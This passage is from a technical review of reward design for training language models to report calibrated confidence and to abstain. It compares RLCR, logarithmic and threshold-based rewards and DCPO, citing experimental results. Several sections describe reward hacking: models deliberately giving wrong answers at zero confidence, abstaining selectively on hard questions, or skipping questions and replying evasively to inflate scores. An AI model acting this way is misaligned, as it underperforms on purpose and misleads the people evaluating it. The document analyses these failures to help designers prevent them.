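λ must be at least as large as the biggest advantage the score gives a wrong answer over a correct one at the same stated confidence. (Damani and colleagues write S as a penalty, which reverses the signs.) This advantage is largest at p = 0, where the convex function G has its lowest slope, so it is enough to check there. The Brier score needs λ of at least 1, so RLCR uses the smallest value that works. The spherical score also needs λ of at least 1. For the logarithmic score, the advantage is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite λ is enough.

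A bounded score therefore guarantees only that some finite reward for correctness is large enough to make the model favor the answer most likely to be correct. The Brier score is bounded, but it doesn't create this incentive on its own because it gives no extra reward for a correct answer.

The same calculation shows how an unsuitable reward can favor wrong answers. If the designer doubles the weight of the Brier score and leaves λ at 1, an honest model's expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1). This is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so the model would earn more by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns zero. With correctness plus the logarithmic score, the expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 0.648.

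| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness minus twice Brier | Correctness plus logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberate error) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Under the logarithmic version, a model whose best answer is 60% likely to be right would get a higher expected reward by writing nonsense, though it would still attempt the questions it finds easy. Tan and colleagues warn that a model may give up on only some questions and that its overall accuracy may even rise during training, which makes the fault hard to notice.

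### Three conditions for a reward that cannot be hacked

RLCR gives every correct answer the same bonus, regardless of its stated confidence. Tan and colleagues drop that restriction. They let f(q) be any smooth reward for a correct answer with confidence q, and g(q) any smooth reward for a wrong one. They then require three properties: interpretability (f rises with confidence and g falls), properness, and "best effort" (an honest model's expected reward rises with its chance of being right). They show in an appendix that properness already implies the weak form of interpretability, so a designer needs to check only the other two.

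Their Theorem 1 turns the properties into a test. A reward is weakly non-hackable if and only if

f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q = h(q), with h(q) ≤ 0 for all q between 0 and 1,

and f is at least as large as g when q approaches 0. "Weakly" allows ties, as with the plain correctness reward. If h is negative throughout, the reward is strictly non-hackable, and honesty and best effort each earn strictly more than the alternatives.

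When the model changes its stated confidence q, its expected reward changes at the rate p f′(q) + (1 − p) g′(q), which equals (q − p)h(q) by the first condition. Since h is negative, this rate is positive below p and negative above it, so the reward peaks at q = p. As p increases, the expected reward for honest reporting changes at the rate f(p) − g(p). This difference is smallest at the lowest confidence because f rises and g falls. If a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one there, it does so at every confidence level.

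For a proper reward, then, the designer only has to compare a correct and a wrong answer that both carry a confidence of 0%. The reward passes if the correct answer earns at least as much as the wrong one. RLCR just passes, because both answers earn 0. The Brier score alone and correctness minus twice the Brier score both fail, because the correct answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0. Correctness plus the logarithmic score also fails, because the correct answer earns negative infinity and the wrong one 0.

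The Brier-log hybrid from the previous section, which gives a reward of q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, passes even though it has no lower limit. Its penalty grows without limit only for wrong answers at high confidence, so it doesn't make deliberate errors attractive. The plain logarithmic score does, because it also has an unlimited penalty for correct answers at low confidence. Tan and colleagues also prove that, apart from constants, the weakly non-hackable rewards are exactly those that a designer can build from answering thresholds.

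### Making a logarithmic reward safe

Clipping removes the infinite penalty, but the correctness reward must still offset the penalty that remains. With *Rewarding Doubt*'s limit of 0.001, a wrong answer's logarithmic score can exceed a correct answer's by up to ln(0.999/0.001) ≈ 6.9. The designer can set the correctness reward to 6.9, or keep it at 1 and scale the logarithmic score down to about a seventh.

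Tan and colleagues shrink this loophole with a reward of 1 + k ln q for a correct answer and k ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where k = 1/ln 202 ≈ 0.19. A correct answer then earns more than a wrong one given with the same confidence, as long as that confidence is above 1/203. Their models cannot go below this threshold, because the program converts a written "0" into 1/202, which is just above it.

The drawback is a weaker incentive for calibration in the middle of the scale. At p = 0.5 the scaled logarithmic score has a curvature of 0.75, compared with 2 for the Brier score, so a small misstatement lowers the expected score by little more than a third as much. The curvatures are about equal near p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, and the logarithmic score is stricter only below 0.1 and above 0.9. It suits a designer who cares mainly about the ends of the scale, such as the difference between 95% and 99%.

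### RLCR in training

Damani and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Each response contained reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, which normally supplies ten paragraphs with each question, two of them relevant. To vary the uncertainty, the researchers supplied eight paragraphs instead, including both, one or neither of the relevant ones. They then tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs present and on six datasets not used in training, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

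| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The classifier in the third row is a second 7B model, trained to predict whether the first one's answers are correct. RLCR did slightly better with a single model. The loss of 0.9 points in accuracy is small. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR's calibration error was less than half that of correctness training, but an ECE of 0.21 still means stated confidence and actual accuracy differ by about 21 percentage points on average.

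In mathematics, with 15,000 training problems, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10 and an accuracy of 72.7%, compared with 0.26 and 72.9% under correctness training. The classifier matched RLCR on ECE and was better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.49 to 0.25, but accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

The mathematics model wrote generic analyses, so the researchers also tried a short round of supervised training on 500 better ones before RLCR. The ECE improved to 0.08, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks dropped to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then put an apparently random number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

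The reward improves calibration more than the written analysis does. When the HotpotQA model skipped the analysis at test time, its ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Results varied for other models. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with correctness training, while Qwen3-8B had 0.23 and 0.36.

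When the model sampled several answers to a question, weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence also gave higher accuracy, averaged over seven datasets, than a plain majority vote. But on unfamiliar datasets, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1, which is impossible for consistent probabilities.

### When models take the loophole

Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic version with a guessing game. The model sees between zero and five draws from a hidden probability distribution over five options, then must predict the next draw. It may also answer "−1", which is never correct, with a confidence of 0. When the reward is correctness plus the logarithmic score, an honest attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of being correct is at least about 65%, and few predictions in this game reach that level.

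The model trained with that reward wrote "−1" on nearly every task, so its accuracy was 0% and its ECE was 0.00. The RLCR model kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. But the exploit is easy to find in this game because the prompt includes both the wrong answer and the confidence to report with it.

On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version did not collapse. It reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, both slightly worse than RLCR's. Damani and colleagues take this as a sign that hacking may often not happen in practice, and suggest that whether it does depends on the data and the size of the model. But the test questions all came with their relevant paragraphs, so the test could not show what the model did on training questions that lacked them, where the incentive to give up was strongest.

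Tan and colleagues studied such questions by training the smaller Qwen2.5-3B under a range of rewards and measuring its accuracy at each level of difficulty. Their modified version of HotpotQA leaves out two sources at random, which makes a question harder if either was relevant.

| Reward | BigMath easy / hard | DeepMath easy / hard | Modified HotpotQA easy / medium / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95.4 / 32.3 | 53.1 / 41.9 | 62.7 / 42.5 / 21.0 |
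| Brier alone | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | 93.9 / 27.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 20.2 / 6.2 / 2.0 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 95.3 / 31.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 53.0 / 23.2 / 9.6 |
| Correctness plus scaled logarithmic | 95.0 / 31.4 | 53.3 / 42.6 | 62.7 / 42.0 / 20.9 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 95.3 / 31.2 | 51.1 / 39.8 | 63.2 / 41.8 / 20.3 |

All figures are accuracies in per cent. The modified HotpotQA column shows selective hacking most clearly. Compared with correctness training, training with twice the Brier score lowered the model's accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The logarithmic score lowered it by two thirds on easy questions and nine tenths on hard ones, and by the end of training the model might answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The scaled logarithmic reward and RLCR's reward caused no such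 losses, although RLCR's lowered accuracy on DeepMath by about two points.

The thresholds predict the pattern only roughly. A model that is right on a third of the hard BigMath problems should earn more reward by giving up on many of them under either hackable reward, yet its accuracy on them fell by less than a point under one and by five points under the other. On DeepMath, the model gave up even on the easy problems. One possible explanation is that early in training the model cannot yet distinguish the problems it will solve from those it won't, so its average success rate determines whether trying earns more reward than giving up. BigMath has many problems that the model nearly always solves, whereas on DeepMath's medium and hard problems its accuracy was below 43% even after correctness training. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking occurs to future work.

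Both papers give a designer reason to compare f(0) with g(0). A hackable reward sometimes does no harm, but it is hard to predict when, and the comparison takes only a minute. The experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Damani and colleagues expect larger models to be more prone to this kind of hacking.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

A designer can also close the loophole by rewarding the answer and the confidence separately. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* proposes Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), which rewards the reasoning tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens for calibration, and blocks each reward from updating the other tokens. The model is then not rewarded for choosing answers that make its confidence more accurate, so even a pure Brier or logarithmic score would be safe.

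The paper argues for separation on the grounds that accuracy and calibration conflict. It treats a model's confidence on a question as an average over all its possible responses. It assumes that the model is overconfident and that its correct responses tend to carry higher confidence than its wrong ones. Training for accuracy makes the correct responses more frequent, which raises the average confidence further. Training for calibration has to lower the average, and it can do so by making high-confidence responses less frequent, even though they are more often correct. Under these assumptions, the two updates partly oppose each other.

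This argument holds the accuracy inside the calibration loss fixed while confidence changes, but training changes both. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and states 90% confidence when it is right and 80% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 86%, which is 26 points too high. If training raises accuracy to 70% and changes nothing else, average confidence rises to 87% and the excess shrinks to 17 points. Shifting probability from wrong responses to correct ones cannot raise average confidence more than it raises accuracy, so on this measure better accuracy reduces overconfidence.

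RLCR could lose accuracy for a simpler reason. At the same stated confidence q, a correct answer gets 2q more reward than a wrong one. The difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%. Once a model has learned to state low confidence on hard questions, it gains little reward by solving one of them. Raising the reward for correctness from 1 to 2 would increase the difference to 1 + 2q, and the total reward would still be proper.

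In the experiments, rewarding the answer and the confidence together did lower accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. DCPO matched the average accuracy of correctness training and was 4.3% above RLCR. It also reduced the ECE from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

DCPO also trains the confidence on a different target, which uses both the label of the individual response and the share of correct responses among all those the model sampled for the same question. The share is a steadier signal because its variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples. However, it is the same for every answer to a question. If half the responses say "1869" and half say "1859", the share is 0.5 for both, even if the model has good reason to prefer the first.

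Its calibration reward is the absolute-difference penalty that Tan and colleagues criticise as not proper. A model minimises its expected penalty by reporting the median of the target. When the target is a single correct-or-incorrect label, the model therefore does best to claim certainty in any answer that is more likely right than wrong. Averaging the labels over a group of responses removes most of this incentive. With eight responses, each correct with probability p = 0.9, the median share of correct responses is 7/8, so the best report is 0.875.

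Damani and colleagues tested a different kind of separation and found that joint training worked better. They took the HotpotQA model already trained for correctness and applied the Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the ECE was 0.08 and the AUROC 0.53, compared with 0.03 and 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that the first round of training may have made the model's outputs too uniform for it to learn well afterwards, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other. DCPO trains both skills at once, so this result doesn't count directly against it. Each paper found its own method better, and they used different models and tasks.

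Joint training rewards a model for checking its work before answering, even if the check doesn't change the answer. Under RLCR, the better-informed confidence still earns more reward, and the reasoning gets credit for it. DCPO removes this incentive by training the answer and the confidence separately, so the reasoning gets credit only if the answer improves.

### A third party's results: RL-ARC

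In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) provide more evidence on the loss of accuracy. They retrained RLCR on Big-Math as a baseline for their own method. The table gives average accuracy and ECE on six mathematics tests, including recent competition problems.

| Model | Correctness only | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% / 0.40 | 54.8% / 0.22 | 56.5% / 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% / 0.32 | 66.0% / 0.16 | 66.1% / 0.15 |
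| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 59.5% / 0.35 | 52.1% / 0.29 | 56.7% / 0.25 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 7.4 points here, so the near-equal accuracies that Damani and colleagues report do not hold for every model. A designer should also train a model on correctness alone and compare the two models' accuracies.

RL-ARC keeps joint training but asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning (r) as well as in its answer (q). It subtracts a multiple of (q − r)² from the RLCR reward if the answer is correct and a multiple of r² if it is wrong. No checker grades the reasoning. Lee and Lee intend the first penalty to discourage high confidence in answers based on doubtful reasoning, and the second to discourage overconfidence.

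With both penalties in place, the reward is no longer proper. A high r reduces the reward when the answer is wrong, so the model should lower r, and the first penalty then gives it an incentive to lower q too. If both multiples are 0.5 and the answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, the best report is about 63%. The most likely answer still earns the highest reward, so the change doesn't give the model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. But if a model tends to overstate its confidence, a reward that favours understatement can lower the ECE simply by offsetting one bias with another.

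That can't be the whole explanation. In a variant with only the penalty for wrong answers, the model can avoid the penalty by stating r = 0, and its best answer confidence q is still p. Yet this variant had the lowest ECE of all on unfamiliar tasks, 0.15 compared with 0.20 for RLCR, and its accuracy was about a point higher. The improvement here seems to come from how the model learns to reach the best q.

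## Setting the reward for not answering

A model that isn't sure when the Suez Canal opened could write "I don't know". The formulas for right and wrong answers don't specify a reward for that reply, so the designer has to choose one, and the choice determines how often the model answers.

Suppose not answering earns a reward of 0. Under the Brier score alone, every answer earns 0 or less, so the model can never do better than not answering. Under the 1-or-0 correctness reward, it should always guess. It should also always guess under RLCR, because an answer with honestly stated confidence p earns p² on average, which is above 0 however unsure the model is.

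The right reward for not answering depends on how answers are rewarded. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is correct. If answers are scored by the Brier score alone and not answering earns −0.21, answering has the higher expected reward when p(1 − p) is below 0.21, which means when p is above 0.7 or below 0.3. The model would then withhold uncertain answers but give answers that are probably wrong. Under RLCR, if not answering earns s, answering has the higher expected reward when p² is above s. A designer who wants answers only when p is above 0.85 must set s to 0.85² ≈ 0.72. Setting s to 0.85 would raise the threshold to about 0.92.

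### The threshold rule

A simpler reward needs no stated confidence. The designer picks an answering threshold t, the chance of being right above which the model should answer, and pays

1 for a right answer, 0 for silence, and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

Answering then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. With t = 0.85, a wrong answer costs 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.67, so it takes almost six right answers to make up for one mistake. A model with a 0.8 chance of being right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 5.67 ≈ −0.33 and should stay silent. With a 0.9 chance it expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 5.67 ≈ 0.33 and should answer.

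The idea predates language models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits Chow, who in 1970 described the optimal rule for rejecting doubtful cases. Under this rule, one answers only when the probability of being correct exceeds a threshold set by the penalties for wrong answers and for abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compared language models' guesses to those of students on hard exams. In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, they propose that evaluators state the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. For example, if a prompt says that abstaining earns 75% credit, a model does best to answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

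Papers write the same rule on different scales. With t = 0.85 they look like this:

| Scale | Right | Silent | Wrong | Average gain from answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error penalty | 1 | 0 | −5.67 | (p − t)/(1 − t) |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0.85 | 0 | p − t |
| Silence at zero, bounded | 0.15 | 0 | −0.85 | p − t |
| From −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.70 | −1 | 2(p − t) |

All four scales favor answering in the same cases, but they differ in how much a mistake counts at one threshold relative to another. At t = 0.99, a wrong answer loses 99 points on the error-penalty scale, while rewards on the other scales never differ by more than 2. This matters only when a designer averages rewards across several thresholds.

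### From thresholds to proper scores

The threshold rule reveals little about the model's confidence. With t = 0.85, the model answers both when its confidence is 0.86 and when it is 0.99. Averaging the rule over many thresholds recovers the missing information and produces a proper score.

Suppose the model always writes an answer and a confidence q, and the program shows the answer to the user only if q is above t. The program then rewards the model by the threshold rule. If the model states q = p, the program shows the answer exactly when showing it gains reward on average, whatever t is. If the model overstates its confidence, the program also shows the answer at thresholds between p and q, where showing it loses reward on average. Understating makes the program withhold answers that would have gained reward on average.

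Let w(t) be the weight given to each threshold. A right answer earns the weight of all the thresholds below q, and a wrong one pays the penalty at each of them:

f(q) = ∫ w(t) dt
g(q) = −∫ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt,

both taken from 0 to q. With the weight 2(1 − t), these come to

f(q) = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²
g(q) = −q²,

which is RLCR's reward. With equal weight on every threshold, they come to

f(q) = q
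g(q) = q + ln(1 − q),

which is the Brier-log hybrid. Both pass the earlier test against deliberate errors, since f(0) = g(0) = 0.

The average loss from overstating p as q is ∫ w(t)(t − p)/(1 − t) dt, taken from p to q. Comparing this with the earlier formula for the loss from a misstatement shows that w(t)/(1 − t) is the curvature of the score at t. Choosing a proper score for joint training therefore means choosing how much weight to give each threshold. Moon attributes the general result that proper scores are mixtures of threshold scores to Schervish (1989) and Ehm and co-authors (2016). If users will act only on answers that are at least 90% likely to be right, the designer can put most of the weight above 0.9. Some weight must stay below 0.9, because otherwise "20%" and "80%" would earn the same reward.

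The effect of equal weighting depends on the scale. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averages on the scale that runs from −1 to 1, where equal weight yields RLCR's reward instead of the hybrid. This is because moving to that scale multiplies the gain from answering by 2(1 − t), the same weight that produced RLCR's reward above. The paper also tries a weight proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), cut off near 0 and 1, which emphasizes very lenient and very strict users. Apart from a constant, the resulting reward is correctness plus a scaled-down, clipped logarithmic score.

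### Behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues want a single model that answers when its chance of being right reaches whatever threshold the user sets, which they call behavioural calibration. They first tried putting the threshold in the prompt. For each training problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, included the scoring rule in the prompt and rewarded the model by that rule. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 17,000 mathematics problems with GRPO and tested it on the 2024 AIME competition. The model refused about as often at one stated threshold as at another. Even at t = 0, where there is no penalty for guessing, it refused too much and often did worse than the ordinary model trained for correctness.

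Wu and colleagues blame a noisy training signal. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why the signal for the threshold is weak. Suppose the model samples four answers to a question, two right and two wrong, and never abstains. On the paper's bounded scale, a right answer gets 0.15 and a wrong one −0.85 when the threshold t is 0.85, and they get 0.4 and −0.6 when t is 0.6. Subtracting the group's average gives advantages of 0.5 and −0.5 in both cases, so the threshold no longer affects them. On the error-penalty scale that Wu and colleagues used here, GRPO's division by the standard deviation also removes the threshold's effect. A model therefore learns about the threshold only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

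The second attempt worked better. Wu and colleagues had the model state a confidence with every answer and rewarded it with the threshold-averaged score. A program withheld answers whose confidence fell below t. The table shows the version with RLCR's reward. The calibration error is a smoothed variant of ECE, and BeyondAIME is a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
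|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Correctness only | 70.5% | 0.223 | 0.877 |
| AIME 2024 | Threshold-averaged | 75.5% | 0.032 | 0.955 |
| BeyondAIME | Correctness only | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 |
| BeyondAIME | Threshold-averaged | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 |
| BeyondAIME | GPT-5, prompted | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 |
| SimpleQA | Before training | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 |
| SimpleQA | Threshold-averaged | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 |
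| SimpleQA | GPT-5, prompted | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 |

Wu and colleagues emphasize a different measure, on which the small model beats GPT-5. They take the ratio of right to wrong answers among those shown to the user, average it over all thresholds, and compare it with the ratio when the model answers everything. On BeyondAIME, withholding doubtful answers improved the small model's ratio by a factor of about 2.2 and GPT-5's by about 1.2 (assuming the reported logarithms are natural). The small model was better at recognizing its own mistakes, but it made many more of them. When answering everything, it gave 0.65 right answers for each wrong one, while GPT-5 gave 2.1. After withholding, GPT-5 was still ahead, with a ratio of roughly 2.6 against the small model's 1.5.

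SimpleQA's short factual questions test whether the skill carries over from mathematics. Wu and colleagues describe the result as comparable to those of leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini's calibration error was high, at 0.451. When they treated a confidence below 50% as an abstention, the small model answered correctly or withheld a wrong answer on 54% of the questions. Because it knew only 5.8% of the answers, always abstaining would have been the right decision 94% of the time. The better AUROC shows that some ability to rank answers transferred, but the model's confidence remained far too high.

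The team also read a confidence from the critic, the part of the PPO training algorithm that predicts the coming reward, so the model did not have to state one. This confidence had the lowest calibration error on BeyondAIME, 0.061, but its error on SimpleQA was 0.665, well above that of the trained confidences.

### Training for a single penalty

A designer can also fix the penalty and train a model for that penalty alone, rather than teach one model every threshold. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, which sets the answering threshold at λ/(1 + λ). They trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth.

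| Penalty λ | Answering threshold | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Almost never abstains; about 15% wrong answers |
| 1, 2 and 5 | 0.50, 0.67 and 0.83 | Abstains on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones; under 2% wrong |
| 10 | 0.91 | Abstains on about 10% of easy puzzles and over 95% of hard ones; under 1% wrong |
| 20 | 0.95 | Always abstains |

The copy trained with λ = 10 nearly collapsed too. It abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. Early in training, the model solves so few puzzles that, under a strict penalty, answering earns less on average than abstaining, so the model abstains more often. If it stops answering altogether, every response in a group earns 0 and every advantage is zero, so training gives it no signal to start answering again. This would explain why λ = 20 failed completely, and it suggests starting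 with a mild penalty and raising it once the model has become more accurate, though Mohamadi and colleagues did not test such a schedule.

On harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, a larger model showed the same trade-off less sharply. Raising λ from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems and raised abstentions from almost none to 34%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If each wrong answer cancels ten right ones, the model trained with λ = 10 scores about 0.35 per problem and the model trained without a penalty scores about −0.25. If wrong answers carry no penalty in the scoring, the first model scores about 0.63 and the second about 0.89.

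Mohamadi and colleagues also compared these models with an RLCR-style model whose answers they withheld when its confidence fell below the relevant threshold. The two did equally well when errors weren't penalized, but the single-penalty models scored higher whenever they were, most clearly at high penalties. The derivation above offers a possible explanation, which is that RLCR's reward gives a threshold of 0.91 a weight of only 0.18, compared with 2 for a threshold near zero, so it provides little incentive to get decisions right at high thresholds.

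The right penalty also depends on what happens after an abstention. If another model or a person can easily take over, abstaining does little harm and the threshold for answering can be high. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each puzzle to their λ = 10 model first. Whenever a model abstained, they passed the puzzle to one trained with a lower penalty. This chain solved 88.1% of the puzzles, with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle.

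### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Stating the penalty in the prompt would avoid training a separate model for each penalty, but the evidence that this works is weak. When *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Yet at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by never answering. Mohamadi and colleagues found even less response when they announced penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 to eleven models answering school mathematics, medical and science questions. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of their answers wrong.

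A model that abstains more may be reacting to the wording of the prompt rather than following the threshold. Moon separated these effects by testing twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of training, on 500 short factual questions. At t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should increase abstention. One model made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of the questions, such as abstaining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

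A model could fail this way because it lacks an accurate estimate of its chance of being right, or because it doesn't compare that chance with t. To separate these explanations, Moon gave the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked whether to give that answer. On a scale where 1 means switching sharply at the threshold and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. Some models relied partly on their own assessment of the answer instead of the probability in the prompt, so the test doesn't fully separate the two explanations, but inaccurate estimates cannot be the whole problem.

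Other studies that Moon reviews found similar results. In RiskEval, models abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the stated penalty, although they would have scored better by withholding answers according to their own stated confidence. I-CALM, which announces payoffs for answering and abstaining, found that models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors, even though the two are interchangeable in theory. Kumaran and co-authors found that large models abstained more when the threshold for answering was higher, but GPT-4o still abstained on 47% of questions when told that a 10% chance of being correct was enough to answer.

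Training on stated thresholds helps only partly. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At an untrained threshold of 0.3, the model should have answered more questions than at 0.5, but it answered fewer (17% compared with 31%). When trained on four thresholds instead of two, it correctly answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made it answer 93% of the questions at 0.75.

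Terven and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a filter outside the model, using Qwen3-14B and testing at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which was used in training. The simple filter prompts the original model to judge whether its answer is true, converts the probability the model assigns to "True" into a calibrated probability that the answer is correct, and withholds the answer if the calibrated probability is below t. The learned selector is a separately trained copy of the model that predicts whether an answer is correct. The table gives results on 2,000 trivia questions, with utility on the bounded scale, where always abstaining earns 0.

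| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among answered | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of four versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

Reinforcement learning made the model far more cautious but hardly more responsive to the stated threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the share of questions answered by 2.0 points, compared with 2.2 points in a control version whose reward ignored the threshold. The differences between versions changed direction from one training run to another, so the experiment doesn't establish that any version is better.

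An external filter applies the threshold by construction, because raising t can only withhold more answers, but its probabilities can still be wrong. On questions from a second dataset, NQ-Open, the learned selector's utility was −0.012, slightly worse than always abstaining. Moon's filter, calibrated on trivia questions, also did worse than always abstaining at t = 0.75 when applied to questions about less popular subjects. A designer who needs an adjustable threshold should still put it in a program outside the model, and calibrate the confidences on the kind of questions that users will ask.

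### Skipping the hard questions

Once a model may abstain, it can game any score computed only from the answers it gives by choosing which questions to skip. For example, a model might have a 0.95 chance of getting each of 50 questions right and a 0.6 chance for each of another 50. If it answers all 100 with honest confidences, its average Brier score (here a penalty, so lower is better) is 0.144. If it skips the harder half, the average drops to 0.048, even though the model has learned nothing and its stated confidences are still honest. A developer who uses this score to choose between versions of a model will favour the one that skips more.

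Error rates among answered questions have the same weakness. On the trivia questions at t = 0.85, Terven and colleagues' calibrated filter let through two answers out of 2,000, both correct, for an error rate of 0%. The learned selector answered 20.9% of the questions with an error rate of 11.3%. The filter is better by error rate alone, but it is almost useless because it lets so few answers through.

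One remedy is to report coverage, the share of questions answered, next to the error rate. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, proposes that benchmarks publish abstention rates and calibration measures together with a three-way score for right, wrong and abstained. Coverage immediately shows that the filter gave only two answers. But it doesn't establish which of two reasonable systems is better, and reporting it gives the model no incentive during training.

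Scoring every question by the threshold rule does both. On the bounded scale the average over all questions is

coverage × (accuracy among answered questions − t).

Despite its errors, the selector earns 0.0078, more than the filter's 0.00015. The rule also distinguishes gaming from justified caution. In the 100-question example, skipping the harder half is correct at t = 0.85 but loses reward at t = 0.5, where each skipped question would have earned 0.1 on average.

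This remedy requires a clear definition of abstention. In Moon's experiment, a grading model counted 20.4% of the replies to the stated rule as abstentions, but more than a third of these did not explicitly abstain in the first sentence. A simpler program that checked only the first sentence for an explicit abstention found almost none for three of the four model families. If the checker counts evasive replies as abstentions, the model can learn to give evasive replies.

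The threshold rule still doesn't measure how confident the model was when it abstained, so abstaining at a confidence of 0.84 looks the same as abstaining at 0.1. The designer can instead have the model write its best answer and a confidence for every question, score them all, and let a program decide which answers to show. The model then can't improve its calibration score by choosing which questions to skip, and the designer can change the threshold later without retraining. The model has to give an actual answer, because without one the checker has nothing to mark right or wrong. The checker should mark "I don't know" as wrong, and the reward must not be hackable.

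This approach takes extra computation, because the model must attempt questions even when its answers will be withheld, and some questions can still be left out. Terven and colleagues compared confidences on all the usable answers, shown or withheld, which is a fairer test than using only the shown ones. But on NQ-Open the model produced a usable answer to only 349 of the 500 questions, so the comparison left out the other 30%.

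## Controlling which claims the model makes

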